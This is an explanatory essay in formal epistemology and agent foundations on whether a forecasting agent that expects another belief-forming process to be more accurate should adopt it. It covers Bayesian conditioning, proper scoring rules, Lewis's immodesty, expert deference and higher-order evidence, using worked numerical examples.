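# When an agent expects another way of forming beliefs to be more reliable: whether to replace its own, and how soon

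## What does it mean for an agent to replace the way it forms beliefs?

An agent that can reason about its own reasoning may conclude that another way of forming beliefs would bring it closer to the truth. For example, a physician may decide that a printed table predicts relapses better than her own judgement does. Formal epistemologists, who study belief with mathematical tools, ask whether such a conclusion is coherent and what it obliges the agent to do. Researchers in agent foundations, a newer field that studies idealised reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, ask whether a reasoner able to rewrite itself or build its own successor would actually make the change. The difficulty in both fields is that the agent reaches its conclusion using the same process it is about to discard.

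Suppose A is a forecasting program. Each evening it assigns probabilities to a list of claims, some about the weather ("it will rain in the harbour tomorrow") and some about arithmetic ("the smallest prime factor of 8,051 ends in 3"). B is another program that does the same job, and A has reason to think B does it better. A might have a log of past forecasts, or it might have read B's code and found a routine for factoring numbers, which A lacks. Either way, A has B and could run it, but does not yet know what B will output.

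A and B are each a *belief-generating process*, meaning whatever turns an agent's starting point, evidence and thinking time into its degrees of belief. B may start from different assumptions than A, respond to evidence by a different rule, or compute for longer.

### Four things A might do

The mildest response is to revise one belief. When the barometer steadies, agent A lowers its probability of rain using the same rule as always, so its way of forming beliefs doesn't change.

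A might also consult B and treat B's output as evidence, like the barometer reading. If it has rained on 40% of the days for which B gave 0.4, A may well move to 0.4 the next time B gives that forecast. A is still using its own rule to form this belief, and under the same rule it would stop matching B if B's forecasts began to go wrong.

A can adopt B by overwriting its own process, so that B forms all later beliefs, including those about how good B is and whether the change was a mistake. A can also adopt B by building a successor, a new program that runs B, and handing the forecasting over to it. The old program may keep running, but nobody acts on its forecasts any more.

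Only adopting B and building a successor raise the puzzle, because in both cases A uses its own reasoning to choose what will take over from that reasoning. An agent that merely consults B can discover that it overrated B and stop consulting it. Once A has adopted B, it would have to make that discovery using B's reasoning. A's reason for the change, that it reasons less reliably than B, is also a reason to doubt the reasoning that recommended the change.

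Consulting and adopting are less distinct than the words suggest. If A resolved to copy every output of B from now on, with no provision for stopping, it would in effect have adopted B. The difference is whether A still uses its own process to decide whether to accept B's outputs.

### Credences, priors and conditioning

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone who is 80% confident that a meeting will go well has a credence of 0.8 that it will. Bayesians build their account of rational belief on credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. First, credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, should be non-negative and add up to 1. Second, credences should change by *conditioning* when new evidence comes in.

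To condition on evidence, an agent sets its credence to zero in every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiplies its remaining credences by a common factor so that they add to 1. Suppose A starts the day with a credence of 0.24 in rain with a falling barometer, 0.06 in rain with a steady one, 0.16 in a dry day with a falling barometer and 0.54 in a dry day with a steady one. These starting credences are A's *prior*, and together they put rain at 0.30. When A learns that the barometer is falling, it sets both steady-barometer credences to zero, which leaves 0.24 and 0.16, a total of 0.40. Multiplying each by 2.5 gives 0.60 for rain and 0.40 for a dry day. In general, the new credence in a claim is the old credence in the claim together with the evidence, divided by the old credence in the evidence, which for rain is 0.24 / 0.40.

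An updating rule alone does not determine what an agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent that sees a hundred ravens, all of them black. Even if it conditions faultlessly, it may become more confident that the next raven will be black, less confident, or neither, depending on its prior. So A and B could follow the same updating rule on the same evidence and still forecast differently, and replacing A with B might then only change the prior.

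### Scoring A against B

Suppose A's log covers 100 days, and A gave rain a probability of 0.9 each day. It rained on 70 days. B gave rain a probability of 0.9 on 60 of the 100 days, and it rained on 54 of those 60. B gave 0.4 on the other 40 days, and it rained on 16 of them.

In this log B is *calibrated* and A is not. A forecaster is calibrated when claims come true as often as its probabilities imply. For example, four in five of the claims to which it gives 0.8 turn out true. The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*). Real forecasters are often not calibrated. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*,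 Brier (1950) tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecast probability was between 0.8 and 1, it had rained only half the time.

A forecaster can be calibrated and know very little. If A had given 0.7 every day, it would have been perfectly calibrated on this log, but its forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, makes the same point in *Reflective Bayesianism* (2021) with the sequence 010101…, where a model that treats each digit as a fair coin toss is calibrated, since half the digits are ones, but misses the pattern.

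Measures of accuracy are meant to reflect both things. On the two scores described here, lower is better. The *Brier score* of a credence is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.9 in rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't. (Brier's own version adds the scores for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figure and makes 2 the worst possible score.) The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a credence of 0.9 in rain scores about 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite score.

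| Forecasts on the same 100 days | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9 every day | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| A with its overconfidence corrected: 0.7 every day | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| B: 0.9 on sixty days, 0.4 on forty | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The middle row shows how much A could gain by revising its method instead of replacing it. By lowering its numbers, A could close 0.04 of the 0.10 gap in Brier score without any help from B. The other 0.06 comes from B's ability to tell wetter days from drier ones, which A could not match by relabelling its outputs because it gave every day the same number.

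Brier wanted a score that would never give a forecaster a reason to state something other than what he thought. The plain distance between forecast and outcome rewards exaggeration. A forecaster whose real credence in rain is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if he says 0.7, but only 0.30 if he says 1. If the distance is squared, he expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for saying 1, so he does better to say what he thinks. Brier wrote that someone who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, provided that the credences add up to 1. Otherwise, a program could give probability 1 to both rain and no rain, and receive no penalty whatever the weather.

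### Reliability in fact and reliability as A estimates it

The log covers 100 past days, but A's decision depends on how well B will do on claims that nobody has settled yet, and A can only estimate that.

Philosophers have argued for decades about the gap between a process's actual reliability and the believer's view of it, mostly in connection with reliabilism. Alvin Goldman put forward this theory in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates it with two bird-watchers who both believe that they have just seen a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert matched what he saw against what he remembers of the species, while the novice jumped to the conclusion out of excitement. On Goldman's theory, the expert's belief is justified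 and the novice's is not, because the expert's method is right more often. Neither man could discover this difference by introspection alone. Credences are not simply true or false, so their reliability can be measured by average scores instead of the share of true beliefs, but B still has an actual long-run accuracy that does not depend on A's estimate of it.

B's actual reliability can be higher or lower than A's evidence suggests. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man named Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day the power leads him to believe that the President is in New York, with no other evidence for it. BonJour held that Norman is not justified in believing this, although his process never errs. B could likewise be very reliable without A having any evidence of it, and if A switched to B then, any improvement would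 be luck. B could also have a good record only because it was tested during one summer of settled weather. A has to act on its estimate of B's reliability, which it makes with its own process. A's prior determines how much weight 100 days of results carry and whether A expects success in July to continue in January.

A's estimate of B's reliability depends on which of B's forecasts it counts. Any single episode of belief formation belongs to many types, each with its own success rate, which critics of reliabilism, above all Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, call the generality problem. Tonight's forecast from B is an instance of B forecasting anything, of B forecasting rain, and of B forecasting rain in the harbour in winter. The problem may well have no principled solution for theories of justification, but A can at least solve it in practice by estimating how reliable B is on the claims that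 A will have to forecast. If B factors numbers perfectly but forecasts storms badly, A has good reason to consult B on arithmetic but little reason to replace its whole way of forming beliefs with B's.

### The rules an agent uses and the rules it endorses

Once A has concluded that B is better, it reasons by one set of rules and approves of another. Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* distinguishes two kinds of belief in a system of rules. An agent has *simple belief* in a system when it accepts the rules and reasons by them, and *reflective belief* when it accepts the further claims that would justify using them. The distinction is modelled on a case from logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Yet mathematicians who work in set theory trust it because they believe it is consistent, and they would stop using it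 if they seriously doubted this.

An agent can also have simple belief in one system and reflective belief in another. A consequentialist judges everything by its effects, including moral outlooks. If people who cultivate the virtues do more good than people who calculate consequences, a consistent consequentialist will conclude that people ought to be guided by virtue ethics. She then has simple belief in consequentialism and reflective belief in virtue ethics. Demski uses the term *reflective consistency* only when both beliefs are in the same system, so that the agent endorses the system it reasons with.

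One claim on A's list is that the smallest prime factor of 8,051 ends in 3. A cannot factor, but large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so it gives the claim a credence of 0.25. B runs its routine, finds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, and gives the claim a credence of 1. Before B runs, A does not know what B will answer, but it can still see that a correct factoring routine will be more accurate than its own guess, and so prefer whatever B outputs. Demski uses factoring to make the same point. One reader objected that a procedure ending in "yes" or "no" is not a probability distribution. Demski conceded that he should have distinguished distributions from descriptions of them, but maintained his main claim that an agent can prefer to run a program and use the output in place of its own beliefs.

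He acknowledges that the distinction is informal, gives no formal definition of reflective belief, and thinks that several are possible. One might count A as endorsing B as soon as a good argument for B exists, or only when A would recognise the argument if someone presented it, or only when A has recognised it. The case of A and B calls for the most demanding reading, since A has gone through the argument and drawn the conclusion, and A could not act on an argument it had never encountered.

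So A reasons by its own rules and endorses B's. Whether it should replace itself depends on three questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether A can coherently think B is more accurate, since an agent with a definite credence ordinarily expects that credence to score best. If so, the second is whether A may act on this judgment, which comes from the process it now rates lower, even though it may be unable to prove that B reasons soundly or will serve A's goals. If it may, the third is whether A should switch at once, or whether more evidence about B would be worth the poorer forecasts A makes while it waits.

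## Can an agent expect other beliefs to be more accurate than its own?

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asked how someone could choose a way of forming beliefs by comparing the candidates' accuracy. He defined an *inductive method* as a function that takes a hypothesis and a body of evidence and returns a degree of belief, so it is a belief-generating process with the thinking time left out. Nobody can simply pick the most accurate method, because that would require already knowing which hypotheses are true. The chooser has to estimate each method's accuracy, and needs an inductive method to do so. Lewis compared the chooser to a reader who wants to buy a consumer magazine when the magazines publish ratings of one another. She could not decide whose ratings to rely on without already relying on one of the magazines.

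### Lewis's test of a method

A can estimate how accurate B's method is by taking the accuracy the method would have in each possible world, weighting it by A's credence in that world, and adding up the results. A can estimate the accuracy of its own method in the same way. In Lewis's terms, a method *recommends* whichever candidate has the highest estimate, and it is *immodest* if no rival has a higher estimate than the method itself.

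A method can be immodest without being reliable. Lewis borrowed an example from S. F. Barker in which a fortune-teller looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". But if you trust a method and it recommends a rival, then trusting it means moving to the rival. If the rival recommends yet another method, you have to move again, and so on until you reach an immodest one. Lewis therefore called immodesty "a necessary condition for stable trust". This argument allows A's method to recommend B's. It implies only that A could not then knowingly keep its own method if it cared about accuracy.

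Lewis then asked how many methods pass, using a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described in 1952. Suppose an agent draws marbles from an urn, each red or white. If *r* of the first *s* marbles were red, a method in Carnap's family gives the next one a probability of (*r* + λ/2) / (*s* + λ) of being red, as if the agent had also seen λ imaginary marbles, half of each colour. The number λ measures caution. After a single red marble, the probability that the next is red is 0.56 with λ = 8, 0.67 with λ = 2, and 1 with λ = 0.

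Lewis measured accuracy using one of Carnap's measures, the average squared error of a method's estimates of the proportions in the urn, across all possible samples of a given size. He proved that, whatever sample the agent has seen, exactly one value of λ is immodest. This doesn't give a satisfactory way to choose among Carnap's methods, because the immodest value is λ = 0 when the agent has drawn nothing or has drawn marbles of only one colour. With λ = 0, an agent that has seen one red marble is certain that the next will be red, and an agent that has seen no marbles is certain that any two will match.

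A numerical example shows the instability. Before any draw, Lewis's equation reduces to λ′ = λ(*N* − 1) / (*N* + λ), where *N* is the number of marbles in the urn and λ′ is the value that the method with λ recommends. With 16 marbles, the method with λ = 2 recommends 1.67, the method with λ = 1.67 recommends 1.42, the method with λ = 1.42 recommends 1.22, and so on towards 0. An agent that kept switching to the recommended value would move towards certainty without having drawn a marble.

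Lewis thought adopting λ = 0 was plainly unreasonable, but he would not give up the requirement of immodesty. He suggested either looking beyond Carnap's family of methods or changing the measure of accuracy, and he preferred the latter.

Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, replied that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up his equations. He argued that once this was corrected, every admissible method in Carnap's family was immodest, and the test was worthless for choosing among them. Spielman proposed that an agent estimating accuracy in light of its evidence should ignore how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence rules out. Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, described this proposal as a remedy and agreed that Spielman had proved his result given the change. Lewis had considered a similar change in 1971, when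 he asked why anyone should care about errors in cases already known not to arise, but he thought then that it would not help an agent with no evidence.

Spielman's result is disappointing for someone choosing a method from scratch, because it rules out no candidates, but it is a more serious problem for A. If every method comes out at least as good as its rivals when judged by its own estimates, it is hard to see how A could ever conclude that B is better.

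### Why no stated number beats the agent's own

The modern version of the result needs only a little algebra. Suppose A's credence in rain is *p*, and it considers announcing some number *q*. With probability *p* it rains and the Brier loss is (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* it stays dry and the loss is *q*². So A expects a loss of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

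The second term is the same whatever A announces. The first is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so A expects the lowest loss from announcing its own credence. If *p* is 0.7, A expects a loss of 0.21 from announcing 0.7 and 0.25 from announcing 0.9, which match the averages in the 100-day log. The logarithmic score also ranks 0.7 as better than 0.9.

A score with this property is *strictly proper*. *A modesty proposal* (Carr 2019) states the general result that an agent with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any other particular set. When the total score is the sum of the scores for each claim, as it usually is in this literature, the result for one claim extends to A's whole list. If A has read B's forecasts for tomorrow and still has different credences, A must expect B's forecasts to score worse than its own.

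The algebra also makes Spielman's result less surprising. Each of Carnap's methods estimates the proportion of red marbles by averaging the possible proportions, weighted by the method's own probabilities. Such an average always has the lowest expected squared error according to those probabilities.

However, the result depends on the measure of accuracy. If the measure is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects a credence of 1 to do better. If it took Lewis's advice, it would move to 1 and stay there, because an agent that is certain of rain expects no loss. This certainty, like Lewis's λ = 0, would result from the scoring method.

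It also depends on A being coherent. Suppose A gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, which add up to 1.2. Its total Brier loss will be 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would give losses of 0.32 and 0.72, so they do better either way. A fully stated rival can therefore beat an incoherent agent, and the agent can see this without knowing whether it will rain. But this gives A a reason to make its own credences coherent, which it can do without B.

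In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski accepts the result for coherent agents and agrees that an agent which has fully spelled out a rival set of credences should not go on thinking the rival is better than its own. If it does think so, it should switch to the rival, or to a third set that is better still. But he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that one's own credences are better than all others, since you can believe that someone knows more than you do without knowing what they believe.

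### When B's output is still unknown

Suppose A's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 and B has not yet run. A is sure that B will output either 0.95, with probability 2/3, or 0.2, with probability 1/3. A is also sure that B is calibrated, so if A learned B's output, it would adopt that number as its own credence in rain. These beliefs are consistent with A's present credence, since 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.7.

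If B outputs 0.95, A expects a loss of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. If B outputs 0.2, A expects a loss of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, these losses average 0.085, well below the 0.21 that A expects from its own number.

| What A could commit to now | Loss that A expects |
|---|---|
| 0.7, its own credence | 0.21 |
| 0.95, whatever B outputs | 0.27 |
| 0.2, whatever B outputs | 0.46 |
| B's output, whichever it turns out to be | 0.085 |

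A knows that B will output one of two numbers. It expects either number, used as a fixed forecast, to do worse than 0.7, yet it expects B to do better than 0.7. Both can be true because a fixed forecast of 0.95 applies on dry and wet days alike, while B tends to output 0.95 when it is going to rain. B's expected advantage comes from the correlation between its output and the weather, which A loses if it fixes the number in advance.

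The size of the advantage has a simple formula. Write *X* for B's forecast. If B is calibrated, the expected loss when the forecast is *x* is *x*(1 − *x*), and averaging over the possible forecasts gives the mean of *X* minus the mean of *X*². The mean of *X* must be *p*, A's own credence. The mean of *X*² is *p*² plus the variance of *X*, which is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. So A expects from B a loss of

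*p* − *p*² − Var(*X*) = *p*(1 − *p*) − Var(*X*).

Here the variance of B's forecasts is 2/3 × 0.25² + 1/3 × 0.5² = 0.125, so A expects B's loss to be 0.21 − 0.125 = 0.085. The more a calibrated B's forecasts vary, the more A expects to gain by using them. If B were certain to output 0.7, A would expect no improvement. In the 100-day log, the variance of B's forecasts was 0.06, which equals the difference between B's average loss of 0.15 and the 0.21 that A would have averaged by forecasting 0.7 every day.

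Demski's factoring example is the extreme case. A's credence in the claim about 8,051 is 0.25, so before B runs its routine, A thinks there is a 1/4 chance of the output being 1 and a 3/4 chance of it being 0. The output's variance is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.1875, so A expects a loss of 0.1875 from its own credence and none from B's.

Once A has seen B's output, it no longer prefers that output to its own belief. If the output is 0.95, A conditions on it, moves to 0.95, and again expects no specific number to be more accurate than its own.

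The same reasoning explains why A should look at the barometer even though it always expects its present credences to be more accurate than any other particular set. Carr's answer uses an idea from Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006), which she calls a *credal gamble*. This is a plan that assigns different credences to different possible worlds, so an agent may adopt it without knowing which credences it will end up with. A plan to condition on the barometer reading is a credal gamble, and A expects it to produce more accurate credences than keeping its present ones.

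No agent can carry out the gamble "be certain of whatever is true", even though its expected loss is zero. Greaves and Wallace count a gamble as an option only if the credences it leads to depend solely on what the agent will learn. They proved that an agent with a strictly proper score expects conditioning to be the most accurate of these options. A can carry out "take whatever B outputs" because it has B's code and can run it. Believing that some perfect forecaster must exist in principle would not give A a forecaster it could switch to.

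### What deferring to an expert requires

So far A has been sure that B is calibrated. Haim Gaifman built the same assumption into his 1988 definition of an expert. B is an *expert function* for A if, for every claim, A's credence in it is *x* on the supposition that B's credence in it is *x*. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) counts Gaifman's condition among what it calls Reflection principles. In the form the paper discusses, an agent that supposes the expert has a certain set of credences must adopt the whole set under that supposition.

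An expert function is always worth using, but A can also have good reason to rely on a function that isn't one. Dorst and colleagues point out that a good expert may be unsure how reliable it is. Suppose that B comes in an old version and a new version, and A thinks each is equally likely to be installed. The new version gives a credence of 0.9 to "the new version is installed", and the old one gives it 0.2. (The numbers are from *Deference Done Better*.) If A sees an output of 0.9, it can infer that the new version is installed, so its credence in that claim should be 1, not 0.9. B therefore isn't an expert function for A. But whichever version is installed, B's credence is closer to the truth than A's 0.5. A expects a Brier loss of 0.025 from B's credence and 0.25 from its own.

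Several philosophers have responded by weakening the condition. Their version, New Reflection, requires A to adopt the credences that the expert would have after learning what its own credences were. A can satisfy this with B as the expert, because either version of B would become certain of the claim or of its negation on learning which version it was. But A can also satisfy it when both versions of B are badly wrong about themselves. Suppose that each version assigns probability 0.8 to the other one being installed. Either would correct itself if told which version it was, so A can satisfy New Reflection, but A expects a loss of 0.64 from the credences B actually outputs. An agent can therefore satisfy New Reflection while knowing that it would do better to ignore the expert.

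Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to let the expert's credences settle it instead of one's own. They compare this to granting someone power of attorney. They prove that an agent has this preference exactly when it meets a condition they call *Total Trust*. This condition requires that, for any quantity (such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payout of a bet) and any threshold, if the agent learns that the expert's estimate is at least that high, its own estimate will be at least that high too. For a single claim, if A learns that B's credence is at least 0.9, A's credence will also be at least 0.9. Unlike Gaifman's condition, Total Trust allows A to end up more confident than B, as A does when it learns that the new version is running.

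This condition also gives a more precise meaning to A's belief that B is more accurate. Dorst and colleagues report a theorem proved by Levinstein in 2019: A meets the one-claim condition exactly when it expects B's credence in that claim to be at least as accurate as its own on every strictly proper score of the standard kind. A's judgement therefore doesn't depend on choosing the Brier score over the logarithmic one. B need not be perfectly calibrated. For example, *Local Trust* describes an overconfident expert whose probabilities are still better to act on than one's own.

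An agent may expect B to be more accurate about every single claim and still have reason not to let B make every decision. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which B is an expert and there are three possibilities, to which the agent assigns credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first case and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third, so the agent expects to lose 0.26 on it. The expert might have any of three sets of credences, and the bet has a positive expected return on all of them, so the expert would certainly accept it. Letting the expert choose therefore amounts to accepting the bet, which the agent expects to do worse than declining. Yet on each single claim, the agent expects the expert to be at least as accurate as itself. Expecting B to be more accurate does justify handing over every decision if accuracy is scored on estimates of quantities, such as the bet's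 payout, as well as on credences in claims.

Deference can also be limited to a subject. Most people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas, an example from *Deference Done Better*. A needs to trust B only about rain if it will consult B only about rain, but it needs to trust B on every question it will face if B is to form all of its beliefs. A log of B's weather forecasts can support only a small part of that broader trust.

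### Doubting one's own hardware

Even an agent that reasons perfectly may have grounds to doubt that it does. Carr points out that whether an agent is rational depends on the state of its hardware, which can fail, or can seem to have failed when it hasn't. In her example, Jane has weighed her evidence and reached a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis. A reliable friend then tells her that her tea was almost certainly drugged with "agnosticillin", which makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence in a way they can't detect by introspection. Jane was not drugged, and her credence is exactly what her evidence supports, but she cannot know this. Carr concludes that Jane should be uncertain whether 0.5 is the rational credence. Carr gives the name *Modesty* to the general thesis that an ideally rational agent can be uncertain of its own rationality.

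Despite its name, this is compatible with Lewis's immodesty. Lewis's test concerns how accurate an agent expects its credences to be, and, as Christensen (2026) notes in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, a method can pass it even if the agent has no confidence that the method is rational. Jane has no more reason to think her credence of 0.5 is too high than too low. She expects a Brier loss of 0.25 if she stays at 0.5 and 0.29 if she moves to 0.7. So she can doubt her reasoning without expecting any particular other credence to be more accurate.

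She can prefer a credence whose value she doesn't know. Suppose she thinks that a clear-headed person with her evidence would have a credence of 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances, and that this credence would be calibrated. Her own credence is then 0.5. She expects a loss of 0.25 from it and 0.21 from the clear-headed credence, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of the clear-headed credence. This gives her a reason to ask a sober friend who has the same evidence, but without such a friend she can't do anything about her doubt.

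Carr's worry is about *accuracy-first epistemology*, a theory that derives all the norms of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy. She assumes that an ideally rational agent knows the correct measures of accuracy and the correct rules for choosing by them, so it can work out which starting credences those rules permit. Richard Pettigrew, for instance, argues that an agent should start from the credences whose worst possible score is least bad, which means spreading credence equally over all the possibilities. If he is right, the ideal agent can deduce that this is the rational starting point, and so cannot doubt it. Carr argues that the theory can allow doubt about what one's evidence is if it describes the agent's options differently. She grants that this approach may be unable to allow doubt about one's prior or one's updating rule, and that this might in the end count against the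 approach. The difficulty is less pressing for an agent like A, which cannot factor 8,051, let alone deduce every consequence of the rules of rationality.

The propriety result therefore still holds for a modest agent, but it only compares A's present credence with other fixed numbers. It applies to any coherent credence, whether sound reasoning or a drug produced it, and doesn't cover what A's own process will output tomorrow. Suppose A's credence in rain is 0.7, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that a fault will replace its output overnight with a random 0 or 1. It expects a loss of 0.5 from the faulty output, so its expected loss from its own process is 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.24. That is worse than the 0.21 it expects from writing down 0.7 today, and much worse than the 0.085 it expects from B.

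## Can a process that doubts itself be trusted to choose its replacement?

A has studied the log and concluded that B is the better forecaster, but it reached this conclusion with the same reasoning it now doubts. Christensen, in *Rationality for the Self-Aware* (2021), describes an agent in this position as "both judge and judged". If A reasons badly, it may be wrong both about its own reasoning and about B. If it reasons well enough to be right about this, the need to replace it is less clear.

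### Ways out of the circle

A's finding that it is unreliable counts against A even though it comes from A, because a sound reasoner would seldom reach it. This suggests that A should not ignore the finding on the grounds that it cancels itself out. Suppose an onlooker thinks A is equally likely to be sound, with verdicts that are right nine times in ten, or broken, with verdicts no better than coin tosses. A sound A would mistakenly report that it is broken one time in ten, while a broken A would report this half the time. If A makes the report, the onlooker's credence that A is broken therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

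A's unreliability weakens its recommendation of B much more than its case for being replaced. If the onlooker was also undecided about B, and A adds that B is sound, there is now a 5/6 chance that this second verdict is a coin toss. The onlooker's credence that B is sound therefore rises only from 0.5 to 0.57.

*Epistemic Self-Doubt* (Roush 2017) explains why A can't simply take the onlooker's view of itself. Suppose A has a credence of 0.99 in rain tomorrow and knows that it does. If it also gave a 5% chance to being confident of rain and wrong, it would have to give at least 5% to a dry day, but its credence in rain leaves only 1%. Roush thinks an agent with evidence of its own unreliability therefore faces a trilemma. It can admit the unreliability and become incoherent, revise its belief without the admission that would justify revising it, or ignore the evidence. The restriction applies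 only to beliefs A holds now, so A can coherently expect many of its next hundred forecasts to be badly wrong.

The circularity is also less serious because forecasting rain and scoring forecasts are different tasks. To compare itself with B, A needs a record of which days were wet, and it needs to average the squared differences between each set of forecasts and the outcomes. Its overconfidence about rain is no evidence that it subtracts badly. Similarly, for the arithmetic claims, A cannot factor 8,051 but can multiply 83 by 97, so it can check a long list of B's factorisations even though it could not produce them.

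This works only if the record comes from somewhere other than the process in doubt. Suppose the rain gauge had broken and A had filled in the outcomes from its own forecasts, counting a day as wet whenever it had given rain a probability of 0.9. A's average Brier score would then be 0.01 and B's 0.15, and A would conclude that it was a much better forecaster than B. Roush describes a doctor who makes the same mistake. The doctor has evidence that he is unreliable, but he checks his diagnoses against his own confidence in them, finds an excellent record and decides that he is reliable after all.

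A real rain gauge doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, because A still uses its own prior to judge how strong the evidence in the log is. If A has reason to doubt how it learns from experience, it can't decide whether to adopt B by relying on its arithmetic alone.

The best available reply to this circularity is that no neutral standpoint exists. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a set of priors counts as likely to lead to the truth only to the extent that it agrees with our own. Christensen likewise thinks that rationality does not require us to justify all of our thinking without relying on any of it, but does require us to respect positive evidence that some of it is unreliable. This reply does not show that A's verdict is correct, since a believer in crystal balls could use it too. But the circularity is no reason to prefer keeping A, because a decision to keep A would come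 from the same process as a decision to adopt B.

In the running case, A can assess the abilities it has reason to doubt by using those it has no evidence against, so it can conclude from a good log that B forecasts summer rain better.

### When the warning is about the reasoning in use

Sometimes an agent gets evidence against the reasoning it would use to assess that evidence. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own thinking *higher-order evidence*. Their standard example, due to Adam Elga, is hypoxia (oxygen deprivation), which impairs people's judgement while they still feel clear-headed.

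In Christensen's version, a pilot named Amelia wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach an airport further than the one she had planned on. She reads her instruments, applies a formula she knows, and becomes confident that she has enough. Then she notices that she is at 11,000 feet in an unpressurised plane, where hypoxia is a serious risk. In fact she is not hypoxic, and her calculation is correct.

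Christensen argues that Amelia should still become less confident. In his view, she can't conclude that hypoxia has not affected her sums just because the formula shows she has enough fuel and that is the answer she got, since this argument relies on the calculation that the altitude gives her reason to doubt. He therefore favours an *Independence* requirement, under which an agent should judge the reliability of her thinking without using the reasoning that the higher-order evidence gives her reason to doubt. A colleague on the ground with the same readings, and the same warning about Amelia, could be fully confident that the plane has enough fuel.

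In a variant of Amelia's case, a friend's note gives her two facts, and she correctly deduces a third from them. The altitude gives her reason to doubt her deduction, but not to doubt either fact in the note. If she becomes less confident in the third fact than in the first two together, her credences are incoherent. Christensen thinks that losing confidence is still the most rational thing she can do, even though it breaks a requirement of ideal rationality.

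Other philosophers think Amelia should stay confident. Roush reports an argument that a norm still applies to someone who has evidence that she has broken it. On this view the readings support Amelia's belief, so she ought to hold it. Sophie Horowitz objects that a pilot who stayed confident while doubting that her evidence supported her confidence would have to think she had reached the truth by luck. If she did this repeatedly and counted each belief as a success, she could build the same worthless record as Roush's doctor.

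### Treating one's own reasoning as an instrument

If Amelia should lose confidence, we can ask how much. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (Schoenfield, 2025) considers the proposal that people should treat their own reasoning as they would a thermometer. In Schoenfield's example, a pilot starts with a credence of 0.5 that she can reach Los Angeles. She knows that her gauge readings strongly support one answer or the other. She works through them and becomes confident that she can get there. Ground control then tells her that she has been hypoxic, and that hypoxic pilots do no better than chance with such evidence. It seems she should go back to 0.5.

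Ordinary conditioning doesn't give this result. Before take-off, an ideal Bayesian already has a high credence that she will reach Los Angeles given those readings. She also regards the later state of her brain as irrelevant to what the readings mean. Following her prior therefore means ignoring ground control.

The result is different if the pilot conditions on the fact that her reasoning gave the answer "yes". Let *p* be her credence beforehand, and let *r* be the probability that her reasoning gives the right answer, whichever answer that is. Her new credence is then

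*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.9, she moves to 0.9. When ground control tells her that *r* is really 0.5, the formula reduces to *p*, so she goes back to 0.5. If she had started at 0.8, she would go back to 0.8.

A could treat its comparison of forecasters in this way. Suppose A was undecided about whether B is better, expects its comparisons to be right 80% of the time, and finds that the comparison favours B. Its credence that B is better is now 0.8. If A then learns that its comparisons are right only half the time, its credence returns to 0.5. This discovery removes the support that the comparison gave B, but it isn't evidence that B is worse.

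Schoenfield argues that this approach fails when the reasoning is meant to report what it is rational to believe. For the warning to bring the pilot back to 0.5, she must have started out undecided about whether the readings support reaching Los Angeles. But someone undecided about that should also have a credence of 0.5 in reaching Los Angeles given the readings alone, which means the readings alone don't support either answer. A pilot who has followed the argument this far knows this and can no longer sincerely judge that they support one, so her reasoning has nothing to report. Schoenfield's diagnosis is that the rules for using the instrument cannot be the same as the rules it is used to discover.

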